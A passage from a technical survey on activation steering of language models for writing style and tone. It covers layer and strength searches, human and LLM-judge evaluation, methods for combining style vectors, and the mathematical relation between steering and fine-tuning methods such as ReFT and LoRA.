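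The second stage keeps the chosen layer and tries strengths within 0.5 of the chosen one, in steps of 0.1. The same rule determines which strength is best. At either stage, the search stops early if a setting reaches a trait expression of 90 with a coherence of at least 75.

The table follows an invented vector for warmth through this procedure. All the numbers are made up.

| Strength | Layer 16: trait expression | Layer 16: coherence | Layer 20: trait expression | Layer 20: coherence |
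|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 97 | 15 | 98 |
| 2 | 41 | 95 | 30 | 96 |
| 3 | 63 | 90 | 49 | 93 |
| 4 | 78 | 79 | 66 | 86 |
| 5 | 86 | 58 | 77 | 71 |
| 4.1 | 79 | 78 | – | – |
| 4.2 | 81 | 76 | – | – |
| 4.3 | 82 | 73 | – | – |

Layer 16 at strength 5 produces the warmest replies, but their coherence score of 58 is too low. The first stage therefore selects layer 16 at strength 4. The second stage tests strengths from 3.5 to 4.5 and selects 4.2, because coherence falls below the threshold at 4.3. No setting reaches 90, so the search runs to the end.

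Subbiah and colleagues set the threshold at 75, stricter than the 50 that Chen and colleagues generally use, to keep out repetitive and incoherent text. But the threshold applies to an average. Four replies that score 95 and one that scores 0 average 76, so a setting can pass even though one reply in five is gibberish. An operator should look at the worst reply as well as the average.

Five questions are also too few to compare strengths this close together. If the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five has a standard error of about 7, so the two-point difference between strengths 4.1 and 4.2 in the table could easily be chance. The operator would probably learn more by asking more questions at three or four strengths than by asking five questions at eleven strengths.

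Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar search that starts by raising the strength until the text collapses or stops depending on the prompt. The operator then searches below that limit for the strongest style that stays within a fixed loss of quality. This would help with vectors of unusual length, for which the range from 1 to 5 may be far too weak or too strong.

### Choosing which layers to try

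Trying only layers 16 and 20 saves time but may miss the best layer, which varies with the model and the target. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, propose a cheap way to pick candidates. At each layer, they measure how far along the vector each extraction example lies, and compute

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the examples with and without the trait, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the two averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. If the standard deviations are 2 instead, the groups overlap heavily and d′ is 1. The calculation uses activations that the operator already has, so it requires no new text.

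Hundia and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full search over 22 layers and five strengths in three models of eight and nine billion parameters. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ cut the number of settings from 110 to 15. On multiple-choice questions, the shortcut kept a median of 97 percent of the full search's improvement. On free-text answers, it kept a median of 90 to 100 percent, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. It did worse in some cases, such as hallucination in Llama, where the three layers raised multiple-choice accuracy from 36 to 66 percent, while the best layer reached 80 percent.

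The five targets were behaviors such as sycophancy and hallucination, so the shortcut still needs to be tested on tone. It also relies on starting the search at layer 10, because a high d′ in an earlier layer could be misleading. Konen and colleagues found that an early layer can separate the examples well without being the best place to steer.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* steered continuations of passages from Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* between a calm and a stormy register. Its full search covered 28 layers at eight strengths each and required 4,480 generated passages. The middle layers worked best, at moderate to high strength. Turning a calm passage stormy was easier than calming a stormy one, so a vector tuned on neutral questions may be too weak when the conversation already has a strong tone.

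### Letting the input set the strength

Subbiah and colleagues use one strength for every reply. For some targets, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues instead compute the strength from the activation in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (2025). They steered four models, the largest with nine billion parameters, to follow instructions about format, length and the use of particular words. To get their vector, they took the difference between the mean activations for requests with and without the instruction, at the last token of the input, and scaled it to a vector u of length 1.

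For format instructions, such as writing in lowercase or producing bullet points, the strength is

α = z − h · u

The product h · u measures how far the current activation h lies along u, and z is the average of h · u over inputs that contain the instruction. Steering moves every activation to the same position along u. In the three-dimensional example, u is (0.71, 0, 0.71) and the current activation has h · u = 0.21. If z is 1.77, the strength is 1.77 − 0.21 = 1.56. An activation at 1.5 gets a strength of 0.27, and one at 2 gets −0.23, which pulls it back to 1.77. The classifier method of Zhang and colleagues also adapts the strength, but leaves an activation unchanged once it has passed the target.

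Length has no single correct value, so Stolfo and colleagues set the steering strength for length by hand. Asked for a movie plot, the model Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 228 at a strength of 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. To make a model include or exclude a word, they averaged the strength given by the formula over many inputs and tried a few values around that average. In Phi-3 the average was about 52 at layer 28, and they tried 40, 60, 80 and 100.

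To choose a layer for format and word instructions, they tested several on separate questions and kept the one where the model followed the instruction most often. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they did not steer. They also rejected any setting that produced text with very low perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model (here, GPT-2) to predict. A model stuck in a loop writes extremely predictable text, so its perplexity is low. Very high perplexity can also be a bad sign, because nonsense is hard to predict. An operator who uses this check should therefore set both a lower and an upper limit.

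The perplexity check missed some faulty outputs. When steered towards writing in capital letters, Phi-3 repeated the same sentences about a film character's redemption. Another steered reply wrongly listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen British colonies. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity can miss factual errors and faulty logic.

An adaptive strength looks attractive for tone, because a reply to a grieving customer may already be warm and need little steering. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also supports the idea, since it predicts that the strength at which each token peaks depends on the context. But adaptive strength is hard to test for tone, because a reader has to judge warmth, whereas a short program can check a property like all-lowercase text.

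### What human readers perceived

Most research on steering relies on automatic scores, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human judgements in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They recruited 227 native English speakers and excluded 37 who did poorly on a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast, leaving 190. The texts came from an uncensored variant of Llama-3 8B, steered with vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The researchers extracted these vectors from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer.

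The study used 19 prompts, such as describing a piece of art, and eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt. Every rater read 48 texts, one for each combination of emotion and strength, and rated each text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the emotion the vector targeted.

| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.30 | Strength 0.35 |
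|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |

Steering did not increase surprise, whose rating fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength. Anger, joy and sadness peaked at a strength of 0.30 and then weakened, so the highest strength reduced quality with no benefit.

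Texts stayed about as easy to understand as before up to a strength of 0.15, which Diallo and colleagues recommend as a moderate setting, but at that strength readers saw only a little anger or disgust. Raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.25 nearly doubled the rating for fear and lowered comprehensibility from 5.69 to 5.22. For disgust, the same increase lowered comprehensibility from 5.70 to 4.66, and at 0.35 it was 2.77. A single strength would therefore be too weak for some tones or too damaging for others.

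The vectors also affected related emotions. Steering towards anger raised the rating for disgust from 0.70 to 2.68. Steering also changed the content of the answers. For example, when the model was steered towards anger and asked about a typical family's day in the 1980s, it described a mother who cannot afford a washing machine and a father who drinks beer in front of the television. Raters judged the emotion and clarity of such texts, but not whether they still answered the question fairly.

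An emotion classifier's scores followed the same overall trends as the readers' scores. Across the eight strengths, the correlation between the average scores was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy and 0.758 for anger, but only 0.157 for surprise. The paper's abstract presents the mean, 0.776, as agreement about text quality, but the analysis computes it from emotional intensity. Because the correlations compare averages, they show that the two scores rise together, but they don't show whether the scores match on individual texts. The classifier barely detected anger in texts produced with the anger vector and instead gave them a higher score for disgust. An operator relying on it might have discarded a vector that worked for human readers.

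The automatic comprehensibility scores came from the same model that wrote the texts. They began to fall at about the same steering strength as the human scores, which is reassuring, though a model might overrate its own writing.

Human readers also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering. The reliability of an average over ten raters was between 0.71 and 0.87. One colleague's opinion of a steered reply is therefore weak evidence, but the average of ten is fairly dependable. The study covered only emotions, in single replies from one model, so the results may differ for formality or brevity.

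### What an LLM judge can miss

A judge's scores depend on its instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints the coherence prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote and Subbiah and colleagues adopted. The prompt reserves a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations or other signs of confusion, but it also instructs the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct. The reply about Kentucky and the thirteen colonies could therefore score very well.

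Judges seem better at detecting corrupted text than at recognising a subtle tone. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge sorted steered replies into normal, on-concept and corrupted, and matched a human annotator 94 percent of the time. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked a judge on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. When the judge labelled a text informal, people agreed only 55 percent of the time. An operator using such a judge to tune for a casual tone would often favour text that people don't consider informal.

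Choosing the highest score makes these errors worse. Suppose all ten settings in the first stage of the search are equally good, and chance shifts each average by about 7 points. The top score will then be about 10 points too high on average, because the search picks the luckiest setting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar upward bias in their results, because they chose each method's strength on the same questions they used for evaluation.

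Testing on new questions removes this kind of luck, but not a judge's consistent biases. If a judge mistakes exclamation marks for warmth, the search will favour vectors and strengths that produce exclamation marks, and the same judge will approve of them on any set of questions. Only a different kind of judge can expose the mistake, so the judge used for tuning should not be the only one used to decide whether to accept the result.

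A second language model helps with judging, preferably one from another developer, but it may share the first one's biases. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used a judge's scores to select the best of 16 computer programs, and compared the judge's verdicts with the results of running the programs. Selection inflated the scores with judges from several model families, and the size and direction of the error depended on how strict the judge's instructions were.

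Human ratings can show whether a judge is reliable, provided the operator does not also use them to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted the instructions of a judge for software projects until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time on a small subset. On the full collection, it matched them 51.9 percent of the time.

Some checks don't require a judge of tone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how predictable each steered reply is to the unsteered model and tests whether steering lowers scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge and skill. It also requires coherence to stay at or above 90 percent of the unsteered level. If the unsteered model scores 96, the steered one needs at least 86.4, which is stricter than a fixed minimum of 75.

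Content needs a separate test, because a warm, coherent reply can still leave out the information the user asked for. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions for each request and then answer them from the model's reply. For the refund assistant, one question might be whether the reply gives the correct number of days.

An acceptance test for a style vector could combine these checks. The operator fixes the layer and strength, collects new questions from the real task, and has a second judge and about ten people rate the replies for tone. Questions about content and a count of words and repeated phrases cover what the tone ratings leave out. If the vector fails and the operator tunes it again, the next test needs fresh questions, because the old ones influenced the new settings.

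## Which styles respond, in which tasks, and in what combinations

Some styles would fail such a test at any layer and strength. Subbiah and colleagues tried their vectors for 36 writing preferences on real writing tasks, and in combinations of up to four, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Performance varied widely between styles, often changed with the task, and fell whenever they combined vectors.

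### Which styles worked

Subbiah and colleagues first scored each vector using the same judge and the same kind of short question they had used to extract and tune it, so these results are a best case. Six styles ranked among the ten most effective in both Qwen and Llama: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions, and capital letters for emphasis. Six others ranked among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplay format, third person, conditional (if/then) phrasing, question-and-answer layout, and the style of a tweet. Some styles worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote without the style.

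The paper suggests that steering works best for styles that models commonly use and that affect the whole text, unlike rhyme, which is unusual and matters mostly at the ends of lines. The claim about affecting the whole text fits the paper's results poorly. Rhetorical questions and emphatic capitals responded well to steering, though the first take up one sentence and the second affect a few words. Screenplay format and third person shape the entire text but responded badly.

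A larger experiment gives the idea some support. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and many strengths. With difference-of-means vectors, 9 to 12 percent of attempts succeeded for surface features such as emojis and bold text. The rate was 21 to 30 percent for what a reply does, such as giving a warning, and 20 to 27 percent for personas, topics and overall framing. These rates average over 45 strengths, many of them too weak or too strong, so a low rate may mean only that the useful range is narrow. The paper's categories also don't match a division into local and global styles. "Respond in uppercase" counts as a surface feature although it affects every word, and a warning counts as something a reply does although it may take only one sentence.

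*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) suggests one reason why broad styles might look easier to steer. The study asked a language model to rewrite text while changing only one aspect of its style. Vocabulary changed the most in 98.5 percent of the rewrites that targeted it. Structure changed the most in 25.5 percent of the rewrites that targeted it, because restructuring a text tends to change its tone and wording too. A vector for a broad style may therefore change several aspects at once, which makes its effect easier to notice but harder to confine to one aspect.

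*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different explanation, based on how the model represents a concept. A model may contain information about a concept but have no single direction that both distinguishes the concept's presence from its absence and raises the scores of the right output tokens. Adding a difference-of-means vector then has little effect. In tests on 24 families of concepts, steering was stronger where such a direction existed.

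Rhyme may be hard to steer because steering adds the same vector at every token. A rhyme has to come at the end of a line, and the right word depends on an earlier line, so no fixed set of tokens produces it. Formal wording, by contrast, suits almost any part of a formal letter, and a model can put a rhetorical question almost anywhere. Bullet points do need a precise layout, but chat models already know how to produce it. If this is right, a style is easy to steer when its placement is flexible or when the model is already well trained to produce it. This explanation fits most of the styles listed, but nobody has tested it directly.

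Small differences in how a style is defined also matter. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B and found that steering worked for double spacing but not for capital letters. Subbiah and colleagues succeeded with capitals in the same model, but they defined the style as capitalising only some words, for emphasis.

An operator can't reliably tell from the vector whether a style will work. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between trait expression and the distance between the activations with and without the behaviour. Hundia and colleagues' separation measure can help choose a layer for a given vector, but Bas and Novak's result gives no reason to use it to choose between styles.

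The first few tokens of a steered reply help predict whether the steering will work. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares a model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens and predicts whether the full reply will be too weakly steered, successful or incoherent. They used it to choose up to 20 steering strengths to try for each prompt. This found a successful strength about 98 percent as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. An operator with dozens of styles to screen could save a lot of computation this way, though the classifier needs labelled examples of steering in the same model.

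### From short questions to real tasks

Operators often tune vectors on questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" because the answers are short and easy to score. Subbiah and colleagues tested whether the results carry over to PLUME, a benchmark of personalised writing. The tasks were 125 summaries of news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia articles, paper abstracts and film reviews, and 100 e-mails based on other documents.

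Many styles weakened on these tasks, more of them in summaries than in e-mails. In both models, second-person narrative and a layout with headers became much weaker. Tweet style became much stronger, though it had been among the worst styles on the short questions. An operator who had screened styles on those questions would have discarded a vector that worked in practice.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding a distinctive style to summaries is unnatural because summaries are impersonal. This is plausible, but PLUME assigns different styles to the two tasks. Summaries had to use rhyme, slang or screenplay format, for example, while e-mails had to be formal, sarcastic or assertive. The summaries may have lost more because their styles were harder to carry over.

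GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and e-mails on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from a stricter judge or a coarser scale. Scoring both sets of texts with both judges would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring.

A steering strength chosen on toy prompts is only a starting point. Suppose a bank tunes a formality vector on questions about coffee and exercise, then uses it to summarise customers' complaints. Each prompt now contains a long, angry message, and the summary has to keep names, dates and amounts. The strength that worked on the simple questions may be too weak to overcome the customer's tone, or strong enough to introduce factual errors. The bank should repeat the search on a sample of real complaints.

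### Four ways to combine vectors

An operator may want replies that are both formal and warm. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for the two styles, α₁ and α₂ the strengths that worked best for each alone, and u₁ and u₂ the same vectors scaled to length 1. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to use the two vectors together.

The orthogonalized method removes from the second vector the part that lies along the first, and then adds both:

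v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁

h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂′

The different-layers method adds each vector at the layer where it worked best, for example

h₁₆ + α₁v₁ and h₂₀ + α₂v₂

If both vectors work best at the same layer, the second one moves down a layer.

The tuned mean averages the two scaled vectors:

h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2

The unit-norm method ignores the individual strengths. It averages the vectors after scaling them to length 1, and multiplies the result by one shared strength:

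h + α(u₁ + u₂)/2

The orthogonalized method and the tuned mean require both vectors to be at the same layer. When the vectors' best layers differ, the researchers use the different-layers method in place of both, so three of the four methods are identical for some pairs of styles.

The table shows results for two styles on the short extraction questions. The drop is relative to the scores of the same styles when steered alone.

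| Method | Qwen: trait expression | Qwen: drop | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait expression | Llama: drop | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
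| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. In both models, the most coherent setting was the least expressive. Only the unit-norm method reached the coherence threshold of 75, and at layer 20 in Qwen it also had the highest trait expression. However, the two styles differed in strength in that setting, averaging 63.0 and 49.7.

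Much of the difference in coherence probably comes from how hard each method pushes. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength α to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. In Qwen at layer 16, the average length is about 15, so α is 30. Dividing by two gives each style a push of 15, the same as a typical vector at a strength of 1. The search for individual strengths covered values up to about 5. The orthogonalized and different-layers methods apply those strengths in full, while the tuned mean halves them when the layers match. The tuned mean's coherence in Qwen lies between the others. A fairer comparison would give each method the same total push.

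With more vectors, the unit-norm formula divides by a larger number, so each style gets a weaker push. With four styles in Qwen at layer 16, each push is 7.5, or half the length of a typical vector. This explains why coherence under this method rose as the researchers added styles. They tested these larger combinations on the summaries and e-mails, where trait expression fell with every method. With four styles, most methods scored zero or less on the scale from −2 to 2, and every method except unit norm produced incoherent text. The best compromise was unit norm at layer 20 in Qwen and the tuned mean in Llama.

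PLUME groups styles that are meant to go together, so conflicting requests are unlikely to be the main cause. One set includes step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands and the style of a children's book, which a human writer could combine fairly easily. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as the number of styles grows, but an operator would then have to retune it for each number of styles, and perhaps for each combination.

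### Why vectors interfere

Vectors for different styles can point in partly opposite directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between vectors for conversational tones in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. A cosine is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosine between the concise and expert vectors was −0.45, and between the casual and empathetic vectors it was 0.46.

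If an operator scales the concise and expert vectors to length 1 and adds them, the sum moves the activation by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each direction, little more than half as far as either vector would alone. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors in the same way moves it by 1.46 along each, which may be too much.

Orthogonalizing the two vectors helps when the tones overlap. For casual and empathetic, it reduces the push to 1 along the first direction and 1.25 along the second. When the tones are opposed, as with expert and concise, it helps one at the expense of the other. If expert comes first, it gets its full push of 1, but the push towards concise drops from 0.55 to 0.35. This is because the formula only stops the second vector from affecting the push along the first direction, so the first vector still reduces the push along the second.

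*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonalizing but acknowledges that some interference remains. Its vectors for warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, and the paper attributes this to examples that contained both traits despite being written to show only one. Subtracting one vector from the other could then remove some of the wanted warmth, while examples that separate the traits better would address the cause.

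Averaging can also cancel useful information. Tran and colleagues imitated individual authors by building a vector for each aspect of their style, such as tone, structure and figurative language. The vectors for one author shared a large common part. Once the researchers removed it, the two vectors in 60 percent of pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Reversing these remainders made the imitation worse and strengthening them generally made it better, so they were not noise.

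In the three-billion-parameter Llama, a plain average of the vectors for four aspects of an author's style scored 0.442 for similarity to that style, below the 0.463 for the figurative language vector alone. A weighted sum scored 0.485. The weighting favored entries that were large compared with those of the other vectors, and vectors that agreed with the rest. All four aspects belonged to one author, so combining them may be easier than combining unrelated styles.

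A single vector for an author's whole style performed worse than the combined aspects, though it avoids the problem of combining them. On Reddit posts, the single vector scored 0.552 against 0.676 in Llama, and 0.655 against 0.678 in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### K-Steering and ORBIT

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, drop the assumption that styles combine by addition. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network to recognise several tones from a model's activations. The network gives each tone a score. To steer, the software computes a loss L, which is the average score of the tones to avoid minus the average score of the wanted tones, and changes the activation to

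h − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the activation towards the wanted tones. With a linear classifier this direction would always be the same, as with an ordinary steering vector. The neural network makes it depend on the current activation, so a reply that is already formal can be steered differently than a casual one. One network covers every combination of the tones it has learned, but adding a new tone requires retraining.

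Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on ToneBank, a collection of questions that a model can answer in six conversational tones. They measured how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the wanted tones. In OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, while averaging ordinary steering vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. K-Steering also did better in most other cases, but in Mistral-7B the averaged vectors did better with two tones, 0.12 against 0.09. K-Steering's advantage shrank as the number of tones grew.

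The evaluation classifier may favour K-Steering because it has the same design as the classifier used for steering, though it was trained on different data. An LLM judge agreed with the evaluation classifier about which method was better in only 10 of 15 comparisons, even though the researchers had picked the combinations where the classifier's scores differed most. With three ToneBank tones, the judge rated ordinary vectors higher in two of the three models.

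Ghasemi and colleagues repeated the comparison with five of the tones and added their own method, ORBIT. It builds a small space that contains the directions of all the wanted tones and changes only the part of the activation inside that space. At each token, ORBIT checks which tones the activation points away from and rotates the part inside the space towards them, without changing its length. An optional extra push helps when the rotation has too little effect. ORBIT leaves tokens that already fit the tones unchanged.

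The table shows how much each method raised the average tone score, on a 0–10 scale, in the two models Subbiah and colleagues used. Unsteered replies scored higher as the number of tones increased, so the gains are more informative than the raw scores.

| Model | Tones | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 2.78 | 0.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 1.37 |
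| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.94 | 0.30 | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.69 | −0.08 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.49 |

K-Steering had little effect here. In Qwen, it barely changed the unsteered model's scores or coherence even for a single tone, which suggests that the chosen strength was too low. This may therefore not be a fair test of the method. ORBIT was clearly better than added vectors with two tones, but slightly worse on average with three. It did balance the three tones better, scoring 0.59 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama on a measure that is positive only if every wanted tone improves, while added vectors scored just below zero in both. ORBIT's average gain with three tones was still less than a quarter of its gain with one.

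### Prompting two styles at once

Prompted styles can also interfere with each other. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, by Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), tested whether prompts can control two qualities at once in models of 11 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a quality such as humour at one of five levels, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1 ranked the resulting texts by comparing them in pairs. The researchers scored how well this ranking matched the requested order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

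In stories prompted for humour alone, the match was 0.81 in Llama 3.2-11B, 0.95 in Gemma 3-12B and 0.92 in Qwen3-14B. When the prompt also included a fixed level of persuasiveness, the match fell to 0.36, 0.81 and 0.90. Clarity was harder to control. In Gemma's stories, its match fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also included a level of politeness, and in Llama's arguments it was near zero even when clarity was the only style requested. Formality and assertiveness combined well in Qwen, where the match for both stayed at 0.91 or above in arguments and stories.

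These figures can't show whether prompting or steering loses more, because Labroo and colleagues measured whether a model could put five levels in the right order, while Subbiah and colleagues measured how strongly a style came through. A model could keep the levels in order while making all of them weaker. The prompting results suggest that the choice of styles and model matters as much as how an operator combines the styles. Some of the conflict may also come from the styles themselves, since a joke can make an argument less persuasive whoever writes it.

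## Steering and fine-tuning as mathematical operations

BiPO trains a steering vector with the loss that DPO uses to train a model's weights, so steering and fine-tuning can share a training method. An operator can also write some steering vectors into the weights without changing the steered model's outputs, and some weight edits only steer the model. Steering and fine-tuning still differ, but not simply in whether they change activations or weights.

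### A steering vector as a bias

The feed-forward network in each layer ends by multiplying a list of numbers m by a matrix W. In many neural networks it also adds a fixed list b, called a bias, which gives the output

y = Wm + b

The layer adds y to the residual stream, so replacing b with b + αv adds an extra αv at every token, as steering does. The steered model and the edited model therefore give every next token the same probability.

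Llama models have no bias at this point in the network, so the operator would have to add one. A fixed bias also matches steering only if the steering applies to every token, including those of the prompt, at one fixed strength. Steering software can skip the prompt or use a different strength for each customer, which a fixed bias can't do.

### A weight edit as steering

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, take a difference of means over 10,000 instructions, each run with and without a style prompt, and scale it to a vector r of length 1. Instead of adding r during generation, they change the matrices whose outputs go into the residual stream, in every layer:

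W′ = W + α r rᵀW

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, and multiplying a vector by r rᵀ keeps only the part that lies along r. If the original matrix produces y = Wm, the edited one produces

W′m = y + α(r · y)r

Such a change has rank one because it moves every output along the same vector, r. It amounts to steering with r at a strength of α(r · y), which depends on the layer's original output, y.

Suppose each output y has two components, and let r = (1, 0) and α = 1.2. The edit multiplies the first row of W by 1 + α = 2.2 and leaves the second row unchanged. An output of (0.5, 2) has r · y = 0.5, so it moves by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 along r and becomes (1.1, 2). Adding the fixed vector 0.6r gives the same result for this output, but not for outputs with a different first component.

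| Original output | After the weight edit | After adding 0.6r |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | (1.1, 2) | (1.1, 2) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.6, 2) |
| (−0.5, 2) | (−1.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |

If r represents formality, adding the fixed vector makes all three outputs more formal. The weight edit amplifies whatever formality or informality an output already has, so it leaves the neutral output unchanged and makes the informal one more informal. It can therefore produce a formal model only if the layers' outputs are already at least slightly formal without a style prompt.

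Xu and Sheng tried eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap, and found that the best α was consistently between 1.1 and 1.4. These values aren't comparable with the strengths of ordinary steering vectors, because α here multiplies a part of the output rather than a vector of fixed length. Changing the formula's sign to minus suppresses a style. With the minus sign, α = 1 removes the part along r, turning (0.5, 2) into (0, 2), and values above 1 reverse that part.

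### From one vector to LoRA

Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, describe a range of steering modules, of which a constant vector is the simplest. More flexible modules compute the vector to add from the current activation. One of these is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small module that edits activations. In its smallest form, it changes an output y to

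y + u(w · y + c − u · y)

where u is a vector of length 1, w is another vector and c is a number. The product u · y is the position of y along u. The module replaces this position with w · y + c and leaves the rest of y alone.

This formula includes several methods as special cases. With w = u, it adds the constant vector cu, as ordinary steering does. With w = (1 + α)u and c = 0, it becomes Xu and Sheng's edit. With w = 0, it moves every output to position c along u, the rule that Stolfo and colleagues used for format instructions. Training can also find a w that points in a different direction from u. If u represents warmth, the module could then make a reply warmer the more the activation suggests that the customer is distressed, even if that information lies in a different direction from warmth.

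Larger ReFT modules do the same along several orthogonal directions. Adila and Cooper show that when such a module works on the output of the feed-forward network, its effect equals a change to W and the bias. An operator could therefore fold the module into the weights, even though it is classed as a steering method.

LoRA starts from the weights. It adds a product of two small matrices, so that W becomes W + BA. At rank one, B is a single column p and A a single row q, and the output changes by

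(q · m)p

This is steering with the vector p at strength q · m. LoRA computes the strength from the matrix's input m, while ReFT computes it from the output. The input is often longer than the output, so it can contain information the output lacks. People also commonly apply LoRA to the attention matrices, where it can change which earlier tokens the model draws on.

The table compares the sizes of these changes for one output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns.

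| Change | Numbers to train | Directions the output can move in | Depends on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 4,096 | 1 | No |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 65,544 | 8 | Yes |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 147,456 | 8 | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning of the matrix | 58,720,256 | 4,096 | Yes |

### What each can do that the other cannot

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering and fine-tuning in the kind of feed-forward network that Llama, Gemma and Qwen use. This network is gated. From an activation h it computes two lists, and multiplies them entry by entry (written ⊙):

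m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The function φ turns the first list into gates, which scale each entry in the second list. The network then outputs Wm.

Suppose steering changes h by a small amount δh before it enters the network. Write g for the gates and s for φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), which measures how sensitive m is to each gate's input. Ignoring terms that involve the square of δh, the output changes by

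W[s ⊙ (W_g δh) + g ⊙ (W_u δh)]

Fine-tuning instead changes the three matrices by δW, δW_g and δW_u. To the same accuracy, the output changes by

(δW)m + W[s ⊙ (δW_g h) + g ⊙ (δW_u h)]

The parts in brackets have the same form. Steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning W_g and W_u if some δh satisfies both W_g δh = δW_g h and W_u δh = δW_u h. This is demanding because a single δh has to satisfy both equations, and has to do so for every token.

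Only fine-tuning has the extra term (δW)m, because it can change W itself, while steering at this point changes the input to W. If the second number in W's output were always zero, no change to h could make it nonzero, but a change to W could.

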